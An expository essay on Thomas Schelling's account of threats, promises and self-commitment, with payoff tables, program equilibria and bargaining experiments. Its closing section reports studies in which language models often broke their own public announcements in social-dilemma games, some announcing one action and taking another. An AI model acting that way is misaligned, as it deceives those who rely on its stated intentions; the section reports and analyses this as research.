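# Threats and promises: Schelling on conditional commitments and credibility

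## What Schelling meant by a threat and a promise

Threats and promises are two ways of influencing someone by making one's own later conduct depend on what that person does. A parent who wants a teenager to study for an exam might say, "If you don't study, I'll cancel our holiday," or, "If you study, I'll pay for your driving lessons." If the teenager studies, the parent who threatened doesn't have to do anything and the family goes on holiday, while the parent who promised has to pay for the lessons. If the teenager goes out instead, the parent who promised owes nothing, but the parent who threatened must either cancel a holiday the whole family wanted or back down.

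The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), who shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics, built a general account of bargaining on this kind of self-binding. As Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He then spent five years in government, much of it negotiating over foreign aid under the Marshall Plan. Schelling published *An Essay on Bargaining* in 1956 and reprinted it as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where chapters 5 and 7 return to threats and promises in the terms of game theory. According to Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, the essay grew out of bargaining between allies, though readers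 tend to remember the book for nuclear strategy. Schelling turned to military conflict in earnest only after a summer in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute.

### Commitment, threat and warning

Schelling's account rests on commitment, an act by which someone visibly removes some of his own options, or makes them less attractive, so that others expect him to act as stated. His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The man would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more rather than lose the house, so simply declaring a limit achieves little. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds the house's value to him. He would now really refuse to pay more than $16,000, and a seller who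 prefers that price to no sale has to accept it. The buyer has gained by making his own position worse, which illustrates the essay's central paradox that constraining an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself".

The buyer's commitment holds whatever the seller does. A threat, by contrast, is a conditional commitment to respond to the other party's conduct in a way that harms both. The threatener declares that if the other party does not comply, he will do something he would prefer not to do when the time comes. For example, a person might threaten to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion will ignore this threat unless the speaker has somehow left himself no choice but to carry it out.

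Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is usually giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway; if she says she will shoot him, that is a threat. The warning conveys a fact about her incentives and needs no commitment behind it. In ordinary talk the two are easy to confuse, sometimes on purpose. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, describes a parent who does not want to go to the cinema and tells the child that there may then be no time for ice cream. This sounds like a remark about the schedule, but by Schelling's test it is a warning only if the parent would skip the ice cream anyway. Schiller, a philosopher of language, holds that a threat characteristically aims to change the conditions under which the hearer decides. This fits Schelling's distinction fairly well, since a warning only reports conditions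 that already hold. Once a threatener has really bound himself, though, the commitment gives him a reason to carry out the punishment, and telling the other party so is in effect a warning.

A threat needs a commitment because, once it has failed, the threatener otherwise has no reason to carry it out. The parent in the opening example wants the teenager to study, and cancelling the holiday after the exam will not achieve that but only add a second loss to the first. Schelling describes an awkward interval after a threat fails, in which both sides would like to undo the commitment but may be unable to agree on how. A sensible teenager foresees the parent's reluctance and discounts the threat. The threatener therefore has to arrange in advance to have a reason to carry out the threat if it fails, or to have no way of stopping it. If he manages this and the other party sees it, he will probably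 never have to act.

The same reasoning explains Schelling's advice to draft threats narrowly. If the line that triggers punishment is vague, both parties will be glad to agree that nobody has quite crossed it, and the threatened party can foresee this. Threats therefore tend to target acts people can observe, such as carrying a weapon, even when the real concern is its use.

### What each costs, and who can release the speaker

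A promise is a commitment to act in the other party's favour, usually if it complies, even though one would prefer not to when the time comes. Schelling wrote in chapter 7 that a promise "is costly when it succeeds, and a threat is costly when ..." He was referring to the cost of carrying them out, and he allowed that being equipped to threaten may also cost something, as when the threatener has to buy a weapon and display it.

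Daniel Filan argues in *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* that keeping four promises gives the other party some reason to believe a fifth, whereas making four successful threats doesn't show whether a fifth is serious, because none of the four had to be carried out. This seems right for two people dealing only with each other. The argument is weaker when a threatener faces many people, because a few will not comply and the rest can watch what happens. Schelling mentions that insurance companies can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, since they have a reputation to maintain for the next accident.

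Threats and promises also differ in who can release the speaker from them. The person who receives a promise can waive it, as when a client excuses a builder from finishing a job, without harming the builder. If the target of a threat could waive it, he would do so at once and the threat would be empty. A threat must therefore rest on something its target cannot waive, which Schelling describes as a commitment to some third party, "real or fictitious". In the case of the house buyer's bet, the seller might find the man who took the bet and offer him a small sum to cancel it, adding that otherwise the house will go for $16,000. The man wins nothing if the buyer keeps to his limit, so he would gain by accepting. The bet binds the buyer only if the seller cannot easily reach the other bettor.

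There seems to be an exception when a threat is backed only by the threatener's reputation with the person threatened. That person might seem able to release him by saying, "Let it go, I won't think any less of you." Schelling argues in a footnote that this offer does not work, because the person making it cannot convincingly separate his later opinion of the threatener from what the threatener did.

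### How threateners bind themselves

Reputation is the most widely available means of commitment. A union that bargains with many employers can announce its demand publicly, so that any retreat will embarrass it in the next negotiation. This works only if the union's reputation will matter in the future. When the two sides will keep dealing with each other, the threatener can also break one large threat into a series of small ones. Schelling, drawing on his years in foreign aid, observes that a government receiving aid may not believe a donor who threatens to end all of it, because the break would hurt both. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it, the first few cuts settle the question with little harm to either side.

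A threatener can also delegate the decision to someone who will not mind carrying out the punishment. Schelling imagines an agent who is paid for fulfilling the threat and bears none of the further costs. His harsher examples are the thugs whom extortionists employ as collectors, and military commanders known for their temper. Delegation works only if the other side believes it is real, which may not always happen. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a ruler used to total control may not believe that an American president cannot overrule Congress. That is about the worst combination, because the president is constrained but the ruler ignores the constraint.

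The most extreme way to commit is to give up control. If a driver accelerates until he can no longer stop, only the other driver can prevent a crash. Schelling says the other driver then has the "last clear chance", a phrase he borrows from accident law. He was fond of a 1957 report about striking Japanese railway workers who sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. He suggested that the train driver's best reply would be to set the engine rolling slowly forward, climb down where everyone could see him, and walk away. The strikers could forestall that by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if the driver learned of it before he left the controls. If each side binds itself without knowing that the other has done so, there is a collision.

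Mechanical versions carry the same danger. Slantchev discusses systems that retaliate automatically, without a human decision, which makes the threat very credible. But a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will occasionally react to something innocent, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere, and then nobody can stop the punishment. Someone who staked his reputation on a threat and finds he has made a mistake can still back down and accept the embarrassment.

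### How promisors bind themselves

People ordinarily use the law to make their promises credible. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. The second is a burden once a dispute has begun, but Schelling points out that a firm needs it to borrow or sign a contract, because nobody would rely on the word of a firm that could not be sued.

Courts cannot enforce every promise. Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner, but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he will have every reason to talk. Both want the promise to be binding, and if they can't find a way to make it so, the prisoner might be killed. Schelling's one, grim solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper grounds for blackmail, either by confessing to something he has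 already done or, if he has nothing to confess, by committing such an act in front of the kidnapper.

That solution amounts to giving a hostage, something the promisor values that the other party can destroy or expose if he breaks his word. Schelling illustrates the risk of this with a short story by John Collier. A man stumbles on a murder, and the murderers force him at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other evidence, so that he will face the murder charge if anyone finds the body. This secures his silence but also leaves him at their mercy, and they cheat him. Schelling remarks that the man should have insisted on evidence that divided the guilt.

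Hostages also reassure the receiver only if the receiver knows how much the giver values them. Schelling imagined the United States sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left, to reassure the Soviet Union that it would not launch a surprise attack. He was certain this would restrain Washington but less sure that Moscow would believe it. Similarly, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may fail to reassure an enemy who suspects that he dislikes her.

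A promise also needs terms that someone can check. Nobody can see how a bribed voter marks a secret ballot, so the briber may have to pay according to who wins the election. For the same reason, employers pay salesmen based on sales, although they want to buy effort. These substitutes are crude because the outcome depends on more than the promised conduct. The voter may keep his word and still see the briber's candidate lose. Sometimes it helps to be unable to make a checkable promise. Schelling notes that the secret ballot is a nuisance to a voter who would like to sell his vote but protects one who fears coercion.

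Where none of this is available, the parties can divide the exchange into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to continue as long as the other does. Schelling offered this observation without a proof. Economists took more than forty years to work out the formal argument, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). In a 2002 model by Lockwood and Thomas, two people who take turns paying towards a shared good often give substantially more than they would if each could pay only once. They reach the best possible level only under strong assumptions, for instance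 that neither minds waiting. In the model, each side's unspoken threat to stop raising its own contributions keeps both contributing.

### Schelling's doubt about the definition

Schelling would not have been surprised to see a promise depend on a threat. In chapter 5 he admitted that the exact definition of a promise was "not obvious". He first tried defining it as a commitment that the other party welcomes, but threats that work only with a promise attached complicate this definition. To make a spy come forward, police cannot just vow to hunt him down; they must also promise him immunity if he does. Once the hunt is certain, the spy welcomes the promise, but he would have been better off if the police had been unable to make it, because the threat would then have been useless.

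Schelling then tried defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. Timing complicates this definition, because if the spy could renounce the immunity in advance and let the police know, he would defeat the threat as well. The definition also fails when people bind themselves by an irreversible act. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its military usefulness, and afterwards neither can release the other. Schelling concluded that it was probably best to regard threat and promise as "different aspects of the same tactic of selective and conditional self-commitment", which one can tell apart by the other party's interest only in certain simple cases.

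## What game theory adds about cost, size and credibility

Schelling's suggestion that a threat and a promise can be two parts of one tactic is easiest to check in a payoff table. The table lists two players' options and shows, for each combination, a number (the payoff) for how much each player values the result. One player, called Row, picks a row, and the other, called Column, picks a column. Schelling used the following table in chapter 5. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

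| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks i** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row picks ii** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

The numbers fit the case of the spy whom the police want to come forward. The spy is Column, who can stay hidden (I) or come forward (II). The police are Row, who can leave him alone (i) or go after him (ii). Column moves first, and Row sees the move before replying.

We can predict the outcome by working backwards from Row's reply. If the spy hides, the police get 2 from leaving him alone and only 1 from a long hunt, so they leave him alone. If he comes forward, they get 5 from prosecuting him and 4 from letting him go, so they prosecute. The spy foresees both replies and hides, because hiding will bring him 5 and coming forward will bring him nothing.

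A binding threat to hunt the spy if he hides fails on its own. It lowers the value of hiding to 1, but coming forward is still worth 0 because the police remain free to prosecute him. He therefore hides, and the police must carry out a hunt they did not want. A promise of immunity also fails on its own, because he gets 4 by accepting it and 5 by hiding. If the police make both commitments, he gets 4 by coming forward and 1 by hiding, so he comes forward.

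| Row commits to | Column gets from I | Column gets from II | Result (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 0 | 2, 5 |
| the threat only | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| the promise only | 5 | 4 | 2, 5 |
| both | 1 | 4 | 4, 4 |

(Schelling's text says that Row gains "5 rather than 2" from the combination, but his own table gives 4, so this looks like a slip.)

Some threats work without a separate promise. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a table in which Row moves first and Column threatens to answer "top" with a reply that leaves both players with 0. If Row plays "bottom", the reply Column prefers anyway leaves Row with 1, so Row complies without any reassurance. Van Rooij and Franke (2012), in *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions*, argue that a threat always implies a promise, because a robber's victim hands over her wallet only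 if she thinks this will keep her safe. That assurance needs a commitment of its own when the threatener would otherwise gain by punishing someone who had complied.

A table can also show how strong a commitment must be. The police lose 1 unit by hunting the spy and 1 by honouring his immunity, so they will keep their word if the penalty for breaking it is more than 1. In another of his tables, Schelling calculates that Row's threat needs a penalty of more than 3 and Column's needs more than 4. If the only penalty available is between 3 and 4, only Row can make a credible threat, and Column loses because he cannot make backing down painful enough for himself.

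### Comparing the expected cost

Suppose a manager who wants a supplier to deliver on time can either threaten to cancel the contract, which would cost the manager 10, or promise a bonus of 2. Both have the same chance q of securing on-time delivery. The manager has to cancel only if the threat fails and has to pay the bonus only if the promise succeeds, so the expected cost is 10(1 − q) for the threat and 2q for the promise. The threat is therefore cheaper when q is above 5/6. At a 90 per cent chance of success, the threat costs 1 on average and the promise 1.8. At 50 per cent, the threat costs 5 and the promise 1.

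Someone who is confident that a threat will work can reasonably threaten a punishment that would hurt him a good deal to carry out, but if the odds of success are poor, he does better to offer a reward.

The chance of success may depend on the size of the punishment or bonus. Suppose it starts at 80 per cent, and doubling either one would raise it to 95 per cent. Doubling the punishment halves the expected cost of the threat, from 2 to 1. Doubling the bonus raises the expected cost of the promise from 1.6 to 3.8, though the better odds may still justify it. The lower expected cost gives threateners a reason to raise the stakes, which promisors lack, provided the other side believes the larger threat.

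Van Rooij and Franke think threats cost less than promises for another reason: a promise creates an obligation to the hearer, whereas the target of a threat won't insist that it be carried out. But this makes a threat less costly only if the threatener is free to back down, and a sensible target will ignore a threat if he knows that.

### How big a threat should be

A promisor who offers more than necessary wastes the difference. If his only reward is too large and cannot be divided, Schelling suggests offering a chance of winning it. A one-in-four chance of a car costs, on average, a quarter as much as the car. A threatener has less reason to limit the size of his threat. Schelling imagines someone who wants the last slice of toast and threatens either to blow his brains out over his companion's new suit or to throw scrambled eggs at it. If he is committed and his companion knows it, he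 gets the toast either way. The equipment for a bigger threat may cost more, though a grenade may be cheaper than tear gas.

It is harder to judge how large a threat or promise should be when neither side knows what the other values. *Threats and Promises* studies governments that try to influence environmental conduct beyond their borders. With perfect information, either rewards or punishments could lead to an efficient outcome. With incomplete information, either can be costly, partly because the target may act misleadingly. For example, a government that hopes to be paid to protect a forest might start felling trees to raise the price.

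A player who makes a large threat also risks a large loss if the threat may fail. Schelling worked out the consequences in chapter 7 with the table below, in which X and Y are positive numbers. Column moves first and can behave (I) or encroach (II). Row can let an encroachment pass (i) or punish it (ii).

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks i** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row picks ii** | 0, 0 | −Y, −X |

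Without a threat, Column encroaches and Row lets it pass. Suppose instead that Row commits himself to a lottery: if Column encroaches, Row will punish with probability π and otherwise let it pass. Encroaching then gives Column (1 − π) − πX on average, while behaving gives him 0. The threat deters him if the first figure is below 0, which means that

π > 1/(1 + X).

Row must also allow for a chance P that Column will encroach whatever the threat, perhaps because Row has misjudged him or the message never arrived. With probability 1 − P the threat works and Row gets 1. With probability P it fails and Row gets −πY on average. His expected payoff is therefore (1 − P) − PπY, which is above 0 only if

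π < (1 − P)/(PY).

If X is 4, Y is 10 and P is 0.2, π must be above 0.2 and below 0.4. Threatening punishment with certainty deters no better than threatening it with a probability just above 0.2, but it is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to Row, so he would do better to make no threat. A threat with π just above 0.2 is worth about 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If P rises to one third, the upper limit on π falls to 0.2, the same as the lower limit, so no threat is worth making.

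Schelling acknowledges that Row should choose the smallest effective threat only if P stays the same whatever π is. He compares this to a world where burglars either steal for money and respond to the risk of prison, or steal for fun and ignore it. If burglars' tolerance of risk varied more smoothly, a higher π would deter more of them and the best threat could be larger.

Accidents are a further reason for restraint. A guard dog fierce enough to stop trespassers may also bite passers-by. If the chance of an accidental punishment is a fraction a of π, a threat that would otherwise succeed is worth (1 − aπ) − aπY to Row. With a at one quarter and Y still at 10, a threat with π = 1 is worth −1.75, and the threat is worth making only if π is below about 0.36.

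Even with a lottery, Row will still prefer not to punish when the draw requires it, so he needs some way to give up control of the decision. Chapter 8 of Schelling's book describes threats in which events that neither side fully controls determine whether the punishment happens. A government that enters a limited war raises the risk of a general one, through panic, a false alarm or a misread signal. Its adversary only has to believe that a general war might start, not that the government would deliberately choose one. If the risk is one in twenty and the adversary presses on, both sides still have nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding a general war.

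The threatener has to share this risk, sometimes from the start. A driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun can speed dangerously until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. But the driver has to start taking the risk to make the threat, so it must be a risk he can bear for a while.

### A stricter test of credibility

After Schelling, game theorists built credibility into their definition of a solution. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing plans alone. Harrenstein and colleagues' table has a Nash equilibrium in which Column plans to punish "top", so Row plays "bottom". Column loses nothing by planning the punishment, because he never has to carry it out.

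In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every player would want to follow the plan at every point the game could reach, including points it won't reach if everyone follows the plan. If Row did play "top", Column would get 0 by punishing and 2 by not punishing. He would not punish, so the threat fails the test.

An unbacked promise fails for the same reason, and it usually fails the weaker test of Nash equilibrium as well. A promise that works has to be kept, so the temptation to break it arises in the expected course of play, where a Nash equilibrium already requires each player to choose what is best for him. The police who have promised immunity could raise their payoff from 4 to 5 by prosecuting. Selten's refinement matters more for threats, because a threat that works applies to a situation nobody expects to arise.

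Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, describe a game in which promises and threats both fail in theory. A seller can spend 60 Swedish kronor to create something worth 100. If he does, the buyer proposes how to divide the 100, and the seller either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The buyer would like to promise a fair share, and the seller would like to threaten to refuse an unfair one. But a seller who cares only about money will accept 1 krona rather than nothing, so the buyer has no reason to offer more. The seller foresees a loss of 59 kronor and does not invest. Talking beforehand changes nothing in this theory because the messages are cheap talk, meaning they are free to send and not binding, but people in experiments behave differently.

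Shavell and Spier apply similar reasoning to extortion in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002). If carrying out a threat would leave the threatener worse off, he cannot extract any money with it. If he would gain from carrying it out, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat after the victim has paid, because he also cannot commit himself to holding back once paid.

Klein and O'Flaherty (1993) formalised Schelling's ideas in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*. Van Rooij and Franke, who draw on that paper, describe a commitment as pruning a game tree, a diagram that branches wherever a player has a choice. In the spy's game, the threat removes the branch where the police ignore a hidden spy, and the promise removes the branch where they prosecute a spy who has come forward. The commitment must also be credible, benefit the speaker and be strong enough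 to change what the hearer does. Van Rooij and Franke concede that pruning is an idealisation, because an announcement alone does not remove an option.

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits Schelling with redirecting game theory. In the 1950s most game theorists studied what groups could gain by cooperating, and took binding commitments for granted. Selten remarked in a 1964 paper that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves, and John Harsanyi, another founder of the later theory, promised to extend his own work after Schelling criticised it. Both men evidently took the book seriously, but we can't tell from these remarks what either would have done without it.

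Myerson also shows how a threat and a promise can pass Selten's test without outside enforcement. Two players first play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, but if only one is aggressive, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they played only this game, each would do better by being aggressive, whatever the other did. But they then play a second game, in which each gets 5 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, while a player who is aggressive toward a friendly one gets 4. Here each does best to match what he expects from the other, so mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both stable.

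The players can therefore plan to be friendly in the second game only if both were friendly in the first. Aggression in the first game gains a player 5 − 3 = 2 at once and loses him 5 − 2 = 3 later. Neither the reward nor the punishment requires anyone to act against his interests when the time comes. But after an act of aggression, both players would gain by agreeing to forget it, and if they expect to do so, the threat won't deter them.

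### Bargaining and programs that read each other

Nash also studied a different kind of threat. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't, and each cares only about the money. Nash's solution gives them equal gains over what they would have without an agreement, so each gets $50. Now suppose one of them can threaten that a breakdown will cost him $10 and the other $30. Each must then gain $70 compared with a breakdown, so the threatener gets $60 and the other gets $40. If a breakdown would cost each of them $20, the split stays at $50 each.

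As Schelling explains in a footnote, Nash's threatener demands only that the two agree on some division, and he profits because the threat has shifted the no-agreement point. Schelling's threatener demands a particular division, $90 for himself or no deal. If he is committed to this and the other person believes it, she takes $10 rather than nothing. Nash's set-up has to exclude such commitments, because otherwise whoever committed first would win.

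This difference helps explain Schelling's dispute with Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who argued in a 1957 textbook that a plausible threat must hurt its target more than the threatener. That comparison matters for Nash's threats, but for Schelling's it is enough that the target prefers complying to being punished.

If both sides make conditional commitments at once, the commitments may contradict each other. In an example from Harrenstein and colleagues, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Row commits to "top" if Column plays "left" and to "bottom" otherwise, while Column commits to "right" if Row plays "top" and to "left" otherwise.

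In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this circle by having each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that acts friendly if the other program's text is identical to its own and aggressively otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces an aggressive response and gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching, even though they play only once. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) traces this program to earlier work by McAfee.

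Tennenholtz called a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium. He proved that programs can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself. *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives a similar result for conditional commitments in general and describes their potential as "essentially unlimited".

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each program must see the other's true code, and its owner must be unable to replace it afterwards. Every program must finish running, or the rules must supply a default action. In Schelling's terms, the program is the commitment, and the theory assumes that it is credible without explaining why. The players must also choose compatible programs, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* does not assume that they will.

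Comparing texts is a fragile way to recognise a partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that compare texts will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Tennenholtz compared texts because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a less fragile program, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Two such programs will simulate each other simulating each other, but the chain eventually ends when one cooperates without simulating. With three or more players, each simulation can start several others, and the number may grow without limit.

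*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to read the other side's code and infer what it will do, instead of proving it formally. This makes the idea easier to apply, but a model can misread the code. That risk is a version of Schelling's P, the chance that a threat fails because its target did not understand it.

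## What experiments with people and language models found

Ellingsen and Johannesson tested their investment game on students at the Stockholm School of Economics. A seller who invests 60 kronor creates 100 kronor, and the buyer proposes how to divide it. A seller who rejects the offer loses the 60 kronor. Each pair played once, anonymously, by passing written forms between two rooms.

Some pairs could not send messages. In other pairs, the buyer could write before the seller decided whether to invest, which invited promises. In the rest, the seller could write when announcing the investment, which invited threats.

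| | No messages | Seller could write | Buyer could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller (kronor) | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Average profit of sellers who invested (kronor) | −12.9 | −6.4 | 8.8 |

The subgame-perfect prediction is that nobody invests, but some participants invested even without messages. Letting sellers send messages raised investment by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.015). The increase when buyers could send messages may be chance (p = 0.125), but that was the only group in which investing was profitable on average.

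Of the 21 sellers who wrote and invested, nine explicitly threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Four buyers complied and five offered less. Four of the five sellers who were offered less accepted anyway, including one who took 30 after threatening to refuse anything under 80. The fifth carried out the threat and rejected an offer of 50.

Seventeen buyers made explicit promises, twelve of them offering 80 and five offering 70. Ten of the sellers who received these promises invested, and all ten of their buyers kept their word. The other seven sellers did not invest, so their buyers never had to pay. Some of the ten buyers might have been generous anyway, since almost half of the buyers who could not write to sellers also offered 70 or more.

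### How a dislike of inequality could explain the gap

Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest that people dislike both unequal outcomes and going back on their word. For a buyer who has promised a fair split, these motives point the same way. Suppose he promised 80 but could get away with offering 33. Breaking the promise would earn him 47 kronor, but it would also put him 94 kronor ahead of the seller, because whatever he keeps the seller loses. If each krona of advantage bothers him as much as losing a quarter of a krona, the extra 47 is worth only 23.5 to him. Ellingsen and Johannesson estimate that breaking one's word feels like losing about 24 kronor, so he just about keeps the promise. A buyer who did not mind inequality would break it. (The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 44.)

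The motives conflict for the seller. Suppose she has threatened to refuse anything below 80 and the buyer offers 50. If she accepts, she loses 10 and he gains 50, a gap of 60. If she rejects the offer, she loses 60 and he gains nothing, so the gap is still 60. Carrying out the threat costs her 50 kronor and makes the outcome no fairer. If the offer is above 50, rejecting it makes the outcome less equal.

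This explanation covers only some threats. Rejecting an offer below 50 narrows the gap, so a dislike of inequality should make a threat to refuse such offers more believable. But the sellers needed at least 60 to recover their investment, so the threats they wanted to make were in the range where a dislike of inequality made them less believable. The model also does not easily account for the three sellers who could write and rejected offers of 50, 60 and 75. With a cost of 24 kronor for breaking one's word, it predicts that all three would accept.

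The samples are very small. If people broke one promise in four, they would still keep ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. If they carried out half of their threats, they would carry out no more than one of five threats about 19 per cent of the time.

The promises and threats also came from people in different positions, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The buyers, who made the promises, had risked nothing and controlled the split, whereas the sellers, who made the threats, had already spent 60 kronor. Ellingsen and Johannesson acknowledge this and suggest studying promises from the weaker party and threats from the stronger, as with a hostage and a kidnapper.

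### Whether people keep promises for their own sake

The buyers may have kept their promises because they had given their word, or because they would have felt guilty about disappointing someone who now expected the money. These explanations are hard to separate, since a promise usually raises expectations. Vanberg (2008) separated them by switching participants' partners after the promise, in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*

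The 192 participants, students in Jena, chatted in pairs before a random draw gave one of each pair a choice. The chooser could take 14 euros and leave the other person with nothing, or take 10 euros and give the other person a five-in-six chance of 12 euros. Most people used the chat to promise the generous option. Vanberg then moved half of the choosers to a new partner. These choosers knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the new partner did not know about the switch. Partners who had received a promise therefore expected about as much whether the chooser was a stranger or the person who had made the promise.

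Choosers who had made a promise and kept their original partner picked the generous option 73 per cent of the time. When they faced a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else, they picked it 54 per cent of the time. Choosers believed that both kinds of partner had similar expectations. When the new partner had received no promise, they were generous 52 per cent of the time, so another person's promise made almost no difference.

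This is good evidence that people feel bound by their own word, and to the particular person they gave it to. It fits Schelling's view of a promise as something its recipient can waive. But about a quarter of the promisors who stayed with their partners still took the 14 euros. Vanberg did not study threats, and people may feel less obliged to carry out a threat than to keep a promise. Ellingsen and Johannesson also raise this possibility.

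### Threats that nobody can withdraw

The Stockholm sellers could always back down, but in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let people make a refusal irrevocable. Their 288 participants, also students in Jena, bargained over 12 euros in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. A proposer offered a split and a responder set the lowest share he would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

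In the ordinary version, the proposer made an offer without seeing the responder's minimum. In another version, the responder could first commit to a binding minimum, which the proposer saw. A self-interested responder should then demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway, but nobody did. Across the games that allowed commitment, responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, close to an equal split. Some proposers in the ordinary version were much greedier, and seven claimed 10 euros or more for themselves at least once.

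Even these moderate commitments helped the responders. By the last round, the power to commit had raised their earnings by an estimated 2.3 euros and the chance of agreement by 21 percentage points. They ended up earning about as much as the proposers. (The paper's conclusion says that responders earned more, but the payoff comparison in its results finds no difference.)

Chlaß and Miettinen also let both sides commit at once, which Schelling had warned could leave them committed to incompatible demands. This sometimes happened in early rounds, but with practice almost everyone committed to 5 or 6 euros, and by the last round agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game. The equal split was an obvious division for strangers to agree on. It is less clear what would happen in disputes that have no obvious fair division or that people face only once.

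The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, but the weaker party's threat to refuse worked well in Jena once it was binding. The threats in Stockholm therefore probably failed in good part because the sellers were free to back down, so their failure is weak evidence that threats are inherently less credible than promises. Concern for fairness seems to have limited what people demanded even when they could have enforced more. Chlaß and Miettinen think responders may have held back partly because a harsh commitment would have provoked proposers into spiting them.

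### Language models and their announcements

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran similar games with nine language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, three sizes of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of Qwen3. The models played six one-round games. In one, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each person gains by ordering the expensive dish because the others pay most of the extra cost. In the prompt, the researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked what it would really do.

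On average the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

These announcements were not promises in Schelling's sense. The experimenters assigned them to the models in every possible combination, and none was conditional on what another player did. Some committed the model to actions that would hurt the group, such as ordering the expensive dish, so breaking them would have helped the other players.

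The average is also hard to interpret, because a model could depart from its announcement at a high rate just by ignoring it. If it always ordered the expensive dish, it would depart from its announcement in half of the scenarios, because half assigned it the cheap one. In a game with six options, always choosing the same one gives a rate of five in six, or 83 per cent. GPT-5 scored 50 per cent in the diner's dilemma and 83 per cent in a game about contributing to a shared fund, whatever the size of the group. Shi and colleagues also had another model grade the written reasoning behind the departures, and most of it showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking its word, as we would expect if the models treated the announcement as irrelevant.

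In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The agents then saw what the others had done and rated how much they trusted them, so an agent that didn't do what it had announced could damage its reputation.

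The share of announcements that models broke varied so much from game to game that an overall honesty score for a model would mean very little. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent in the diner's dilemma, but 15.3 per cent in a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's reward. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game and 61.9 per cent in one where somebody had to volunteer to bear a cost for the group. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 per cent in a game about overfishing to 98.6 per cent in one about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded.

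Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the other players. Agents in all-Llama groups usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each per round, while agents in all-GPT-5.2 groups, who ordered the expensive dish, earned 2.00. Some agents also became more truthful with experience. Claude broke every announcement in its first round of the diner's dilemma, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that.

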